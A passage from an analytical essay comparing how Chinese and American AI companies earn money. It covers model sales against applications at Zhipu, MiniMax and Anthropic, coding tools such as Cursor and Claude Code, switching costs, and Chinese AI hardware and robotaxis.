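The table leaves out Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which probably earn a good deal from AI but report it as part of much larger businesses. The national gap is therefore smaller than the table shows, though it also leaves out Google and Microsoft.

High revenue has not brought steady profits in either country. Zhipu's adjusted loss was 2.1 yuan per yuan of revenue, and it spent more than twice its revenue on research. MiniMax's adjusted loss was about $2.50 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion, as its growth slowed and its costs jumped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

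### Models outsold applications

Zhipu and MiniMax are useful for testing the argument for applications because they sell more than one kind of product. MiniMax began mainly as an application company, with products such as the Hailuo video generator. Its revenue from applications doubled in a year to $42.6 million, but its revenue from model access and other services for companies rose eightfold to $73.9 million, according to Bu, in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. Applications fell from 70 per cent of its revenue to 37 per cent.

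Zhipu used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines, which is close to what Zhou Hongyi had recommended. That business shrank by a fifth. Revenue from its API and related services, including a coding subscription, grew to 28 times its level a year earlier and made up 86.5 per cent of the total. Zhipu's agents for companies, its nearest equivalent to an application business, brought in four times as much as before but still only 6 per cent of revenue, according to Li's *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*.

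Both companies therefore grew mainly by selling models, the business that Zhou and Robin Li had advised most Chinese companies to leave to others. Some of the two companies' customers presumably use the models to build applications, so application companies may be doing better than these accounts suggest. But a model developer also earns revenue from customers who pay with investors' money, whether or not anyone buys the applications they build.

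Zhipu's average API price roughly doubled between the start of the year and August, while the number of tokens it processed rose more than fortyfold, so low prices don't explain its growth. Moonshot's annualised revenue more than tripled in the two months around the release of Kimi K3. When these companies' models improved, customers bought more and, at Zhipu at least, paid more per token.

Chinese customers have also begun to pay. MiniMax's revenue in mainland China grew more than fivefold, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million, while its foreign revenue grew a little over threefold. The company still earned 61 per cent of its revenue abroad. TMTPost's account of the home market was probably accurate in 2025, but it may be getting out of date.

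### An Xiaopeng's comparison

In June 2025 a Peking University website published a speech by An Xiaopeng, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, which sells both models and applications. In *Software Industry Boom Serves as a Barometer*, An (2025) judged that the gap between the two countries was narrowing in models but widening in applications. Zhou and Lee had forecast nearly the reverse.

An was wrong to say that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had annualised revenue of $13 billion, up 175 per cent. Microsoft gave those numbers in its January 2025 results for its whole AI business, which also rents models and computing power to other companies. Copilot's share must have been smaller, so the figure is of little use for judging how much applications in particular earn.

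His other figures have similar problems. He estimated that China's revenue from large models was 1 per cent of America's, but that figure doesn't cover revenue from applications. He also counted 98 new AI companies in China against 1,000 in the United States. TMTPost counted 1,380 new Chinese ones in the first half of 2025 alone, so they must have defined "AI company" very differently.

An may still have been right about the direction. Cursor, the American coding tool, had annualised revenue of $500 million by August 2025, according to TMTPost. That is more than twice what MiniMax and Zhipu together earned in all of 2025. Lovable, another coding tool, had reached $100 million in eight months.

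An blamed China's fragmented business market and Chinese companies' preference for running software on their own machines. As a cloud executive, he has an obvious reason to dislike that preference, but Zhipu's accounts partly support his view, since the company's growth came when it moved from private installations to selling over the internet.

### What a better model is worth

Yao Shunyu of Tencent thinks companies that sell applications to businesses would earn less with a cheap, second-rate model, because their customers lose time on its mistakes. In his example, as translated by Geopolitechs, the best model gets nine tasks in ten right and a weaker one gets five. An application company that could earn as much with the weaker model would have little to fear from the American lead.

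His argument can be put as a rule. The better model is the better buy if:

extra price per task < difference in success rate × cost of fixing a failure

The table applies the rule to two invented companies. Fixing a failure costs $30 in employee time at the first and $10 at the second, where wages are lower.

| Difference in success rate | Worth paying extra, if a failure costs $30 | Worth paying extra, if a failure costs $10 |
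|---|---|---|
| 40 percentage points (Yao's example) | $12.00 a task | $4.00 a task |
| 10 percentage points | $3.00 a task | $1.00 a task |
| 2 percentage points | $0.60 a task | $0.20 a task |

Real prices are in the same range. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $10 a task at its highest setting and $1 at its lowest. Paying $9 more would make sense only for the high-wage company in Yao's example.

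Much of the disagreement about dependence is therefore about which row of the table is realistic. Alvin Graylin, who thinks small differences in quality don't matter to most customers, has the bottom row in mind, while Yao has the top one. Each row is realistic for some tasks, because models differ little on easy tasks and a great deal on hard ones. A company that summarises emails can choose by price, but one that rewrites banking software probably can't. The rule also holds only if somebody notices each failure, so the stronger model is worth more than the table shows where a mistake could go unnoticed.

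The right-hand column helps to explain the Chinese market. Where wages are lower, a company has less reason to pay for the best model, or for any AI tool. A Chinese application company could therefore manage with a cheaper model in its home market, but it couldn't charge much for its product.

Consumer products depend less on the model. Yao said that the number of daily users often has no relation to the model's intelligence, and sometimes falls as intelligence rises. If someone asks what to eat today, he said, knowing the weather, the neighbourhood and what the person's spouse likes helps more than having a better model. Tencent, his employer, runs WeChat and has a lot of such information.

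This is a good reason to expect strong Chinese consumer applications, but TMTPost found that consumers were the customers least willing to pay. In 2024 Kai-Fu Lee expected consumer applications to take off in 2025, but by February 2026 he had come to a view similar to TMTPost's. Li's English summary of his conversation with Jiang Changjian reports that there were fewer openings than expected for consumer software start-ups in China. Lee advised founders to work in areas the giants were overlooking, and to sell to businesses or make AI hardware.

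### Coding tools

Programming has earned more than any other application so far. Anthropic, which makes models, also sells its own programming tool, Claude Code. Cursor began with a tool and paid to use other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so it was competing with one of its suppliers.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of corporate coding at 54 per cent. The share is less certain than it looks because it comes from a survey of 495 American decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out. Even so, Anthropic had evidently taken a large part of a market that customers of its models were also trying to serve.

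Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said at AGI-Next that model developers will absorb any application that solves a problem easy enough to handle with a small change to a model. He thought an application company could survive by staying ahead in its own field, even by six months. Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, thought start-ups had a chance if they were better than the model companies at making products. Otherwise he expected the model companies to win, because when they meet a problem they can "burn GPUs" and train a better model.

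Lin added that this had become easier. Customers used to send Alibaba poor-quality data for fine-tuning, and cleaning it took a lot of work. He said that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through feedback on its attempts, could often fix a weakness with a set of real requests and a little training, even without carefully labelled answers. Lin joked that his job didn't qualify him to advise start-ups, and both men worked for model developers, which gave them reason to think this way.

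Cursor responded by making its own model, Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. In March 2026, K2.5 was more than 9 points behind the best American model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A successful application company therefore judged that a model well short of the frontier was good enough to build on.

Unlike Moonshot, Cursor also had many programmers using its tool all day. Yao said Cursor was training on live data from its users every few hours. From such data, a company can learn which suggestions programmers keep and which they delete. An application company with this data can improve a second-rate model for its own purpose, much as Zhou had argued in 2023, although Zhou was talking about hospitals and factories in China.

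Composer 2 is K2.5 with further training, so its success wouldn't show that customers were content with K2.5 itself. Cursor has also let its users choose among several companies' models, so programmers who wanted the best one could use it without leaving Cursor.

In this case a Chinese company made the model and an American company sold the application, so it also doesn't support a division of labour in which Americans make the models and the Chinese make the applications. Moonshot seems to have noticed that the application company was earning the money. Under the licence for Kimi K3, a company that hosts the model commercially and earns more than $20 million from it in 12 months must sign a separate agreement. Moonshot was also discussing a 30 per cent share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to a Reuters report that Yang cites. Application companies that rely on free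 Chinese models therefore can't assume that future models will also be free.

### Who keeps the customer

Graylin argues that competition should push the profit on models towards zero, because those from five or six laboratories and a number of open models score within a few points of each other and are easy to swap (Grace and Graylin, *Virtual Fireside*). He expects the money to go to owners of things that take years to build, such as power supply, and to companies that already have customers, data and a place in people's daily work.

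His premise was reasonable in July 2026, when Kimi K3 had just come out. It looks weaker after the autumn, when the best American model moved 18 points ahead of the best Chinese one on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's sales don't fit it well either. The number of customers paying it at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, although much cheaper models were available throughout.

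But some of those customers were unhappy about the cost. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the American company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". If many switch, Anthropic's revenue could fall as fast as it rose, because much of it depends on how much customers use its models.

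PitchBook thinks customers won't switch easily. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but says Claude Code is built into customers' procedures for testing and releasing software, so a rival with a slightly better model can't quickly replace it. Graylin says that switching costs nothing. The two are describing different situations. A programmer can change the model inside Cursor with a click, while a bank that has built its security checks around one tool may need months to move. On either account, the company that controls the tool has the advantage, whether it is an application company like Cursor or a model developer like Anthropic.

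The private data that Lee calls a company's moat protect the company that owns them more than the start-up that sells it an agent. A hospital, for example, can change its agent supplier and keep its records. Lin's point about training on real requests also applies less here, because a model developer can't learn from requests it never sees.

Yao stressed the value of the best model, but he also said that a company could get ten or even a hundred times the return from an existing model by using it better. He gave no measurements, and a hundredfold gain must be rare. But if he is even partly right, a skilled application company with a slightly older model could beat a careless one with the newest. If two companies were equally skilled, the one with the best model would still have an advantage.

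Revenue may also understate what applications are worth. Graylin expects most of the value to reach users as savings, which AI companies don't record as income. For example, Gordon says AI tools have cut the cost of making a short video drama in China to about 100,000 yuan, a tenth of the usual amount. The producer saves about 900,000 yuan, and only a fraction of the remaining cost is likely to go to the AI supplier. China could gain a lot from applications in this way without producing an application company as large as Cursor.

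### AI hardware

The people TMTPost interviewed were much more hopeful about AI devices, such as smart glasses, wearables, robots and smart cars, than about software. China already has companies such as the drone maker DJI and the phone maker Xiaomi, with suppliers and experienced engineers nearby, many of them around Shenzhen. A founder there can have a new part made and tested quickly. American start-ups can pay to use the same models, but they can't use those factories as easily.

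Customers are also used to paying for objects. Someone who won't subscribe to an AI agent may still buy a pair of glasses that contains one. Many devices use small models that run on modest chips, so they depend less on frontier models than a coding tool does.

China had about 1,180 AI hardware companies operating by June 2025, according to TMTPost. Founders registered 312 new ones in the first half of that year, 73 per cent more than in the same period of 2024. The companies raised 17.6 billion yuan in 178 funding rounds, a 2.1-fold increase. These totals leave out much of the investment in humanoid robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

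The hardware funding total is about $2.4 billion, more than CB Insights counted for all Chinese AI companies in the same months, so it must include many companies that CB Insights wouldn't call AI companies. Some of the software developers likewise complained that certain devices were ordinary hardware with a basic algorithm added. TMTPost replied by predicting that the devices would become more intelligent as small models improved, which may well happen.

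The numbers of companies and funding rounds also reflect investors' hopes more than sales. The robot maker Unitree's profit is better evidence. When the company applied to list its shares in Shanghai, it reported an adjusted net profit of roughly 600 million yuan ($87 million), while Zhipu and MiniMax were losing several times their revenue. Gordon notes that many other robot makers, in China and abroad, still lose money.

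Chinese companies are also selling automated driving abroad. Pony AI began Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb in April 2026, with Uber and the Croatian company Verne, and WeRide runs a robotaxi service in Dubai, also with Uber. As in the software business, an American company deals with the customers. But a robotaxi company must supply and maintain its cars, so it is harder to replace than a company that supplies a model through an API.

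Unitree's profit doesn't show how much its customers are paying for the AI, because they may be buying a well-made, cheap machine that they program themselves. Sales of the same device with and without its AI features, at different prices, would show how much buyers value the AI. If they paid much more for the version with AI, hardware would be a case of Chinese companies earning money from AI applications, rather than another success for Chinese manufacturing.
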